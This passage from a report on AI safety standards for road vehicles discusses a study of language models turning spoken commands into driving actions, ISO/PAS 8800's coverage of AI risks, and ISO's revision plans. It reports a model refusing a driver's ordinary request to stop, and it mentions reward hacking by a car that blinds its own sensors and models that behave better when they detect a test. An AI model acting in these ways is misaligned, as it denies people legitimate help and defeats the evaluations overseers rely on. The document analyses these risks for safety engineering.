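End-to-end learning also makes it harder to divide up the car's risk, because a single network may have no intermediate targets and has to meet the target for the whole car. A company relying on driving alone would need 3 million kilometres without an undesired event to show, at 95 percent confidence, that such events occur no more than once per million kilometres.

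### Language models and the driver's intention

Some researchers have gone further and connected language models to a car's controls. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken commands into vehicle instructions. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four language models in simulated highway, intersection and parking situations.

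The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took an average of 1.8 seconds from command to action. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 25 metres in that time. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. The slowest response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds, in which a car would travel almost 1.5 kilometres at that speed. The researchers concluded that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for controlling a car in real time.

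Some actions were also wrong. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to assist. When the speech recogniser returned nothing for a command to slow down and move right, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The second error could occur in any system that acts on an empty input, and a simple programmed check would prevent it.

The study does not show how common such errors are, because one refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 17 percent. The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of a simple keyword rule, but that rule changed lanes when the driver asked to speed up, so disagreement with it was not necessarily a mistake. Feakins and colleagues treat the results as proof that such failures are possible, which is enough that a safety case must address them.

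They regard the refusal as a value alignment problem. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as AI behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. Reward modelling usually means training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then training the first to give answers that the second rates highly.

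A carmaker that buys a finished language model cannot easily use all these measures. The developer has already trained the model to refuse some requests, and the carmaker may not know which ones or be able to change the training. The carmaker can instruct the model in plain text to obey commands to stop, but Feakins and colleagues note that this is untested in safety-critical uses. A programmed stop command that bypasses the language model would be safer.

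### Which AI safety concerns ISO took up

The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has one section on distributional shift and another on data unlike the training examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists distributional shift as its fifth problem. Automotive engineers had taken up the concern by 2017, and it fits SOTIF's search for unknown scenarios.

The draft gives less attention to adversarial inputs. It has no heading on them, although it suggests adversarial testing as a measure for value alignment. Feakins and colleagues take this to include probing a model for harmful abilities, which is different from proving that small changes to an image leave a detector's output unchanged. Other documents also deal with attackers. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, listed a planned annex on the safety and cybersecurity of AI in ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving.

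The specification covers wrong objectives only briefly. The draft's section "Alignment of intention" is about a page at most, and Feakins and colleagues count only a few short sections on value alignment in the published text. That may be enough for a detector trained to match labelled images, where the errors that matter are mostly missed or false detections, but it is little help with a car that gains reward by blinding its own sensors. ISO's emphasis on supervised learning leaves a gap similar to that in the 2018 Waterloo report, which did not cover reinforcement learning.

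None of the draft's headings mention deliberate evasion, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. This was reasonable for the systems ISO mainly had in mind, such as pedestrian detectors. If manufacturers let general-purpose language models plan a car's actions, the models' test results will need the same scrutiny as those of other language-model agents.

### From specification to standard

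ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish guidance before a full international standard is ready. On 10 February 2026 ISO changed the document's status to "to be revised". It first considered another specification in several parts. On 3 March it received a proposal to write *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* as a full standard, and on 16 March it abandoned the earlier proposal to write that part as a specification.

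On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. The planned scope refers to dangerous behaviour caused by "AI errors" instead of listing output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so what it covers will depend largely on how Part 1 defines an error.

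The working group on safety and AI has also started a technical report with examples. The German standards body DIN lists it as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and gives 2 June 2026 as its starting date. The 2024 specification remains published while ISO revises it.
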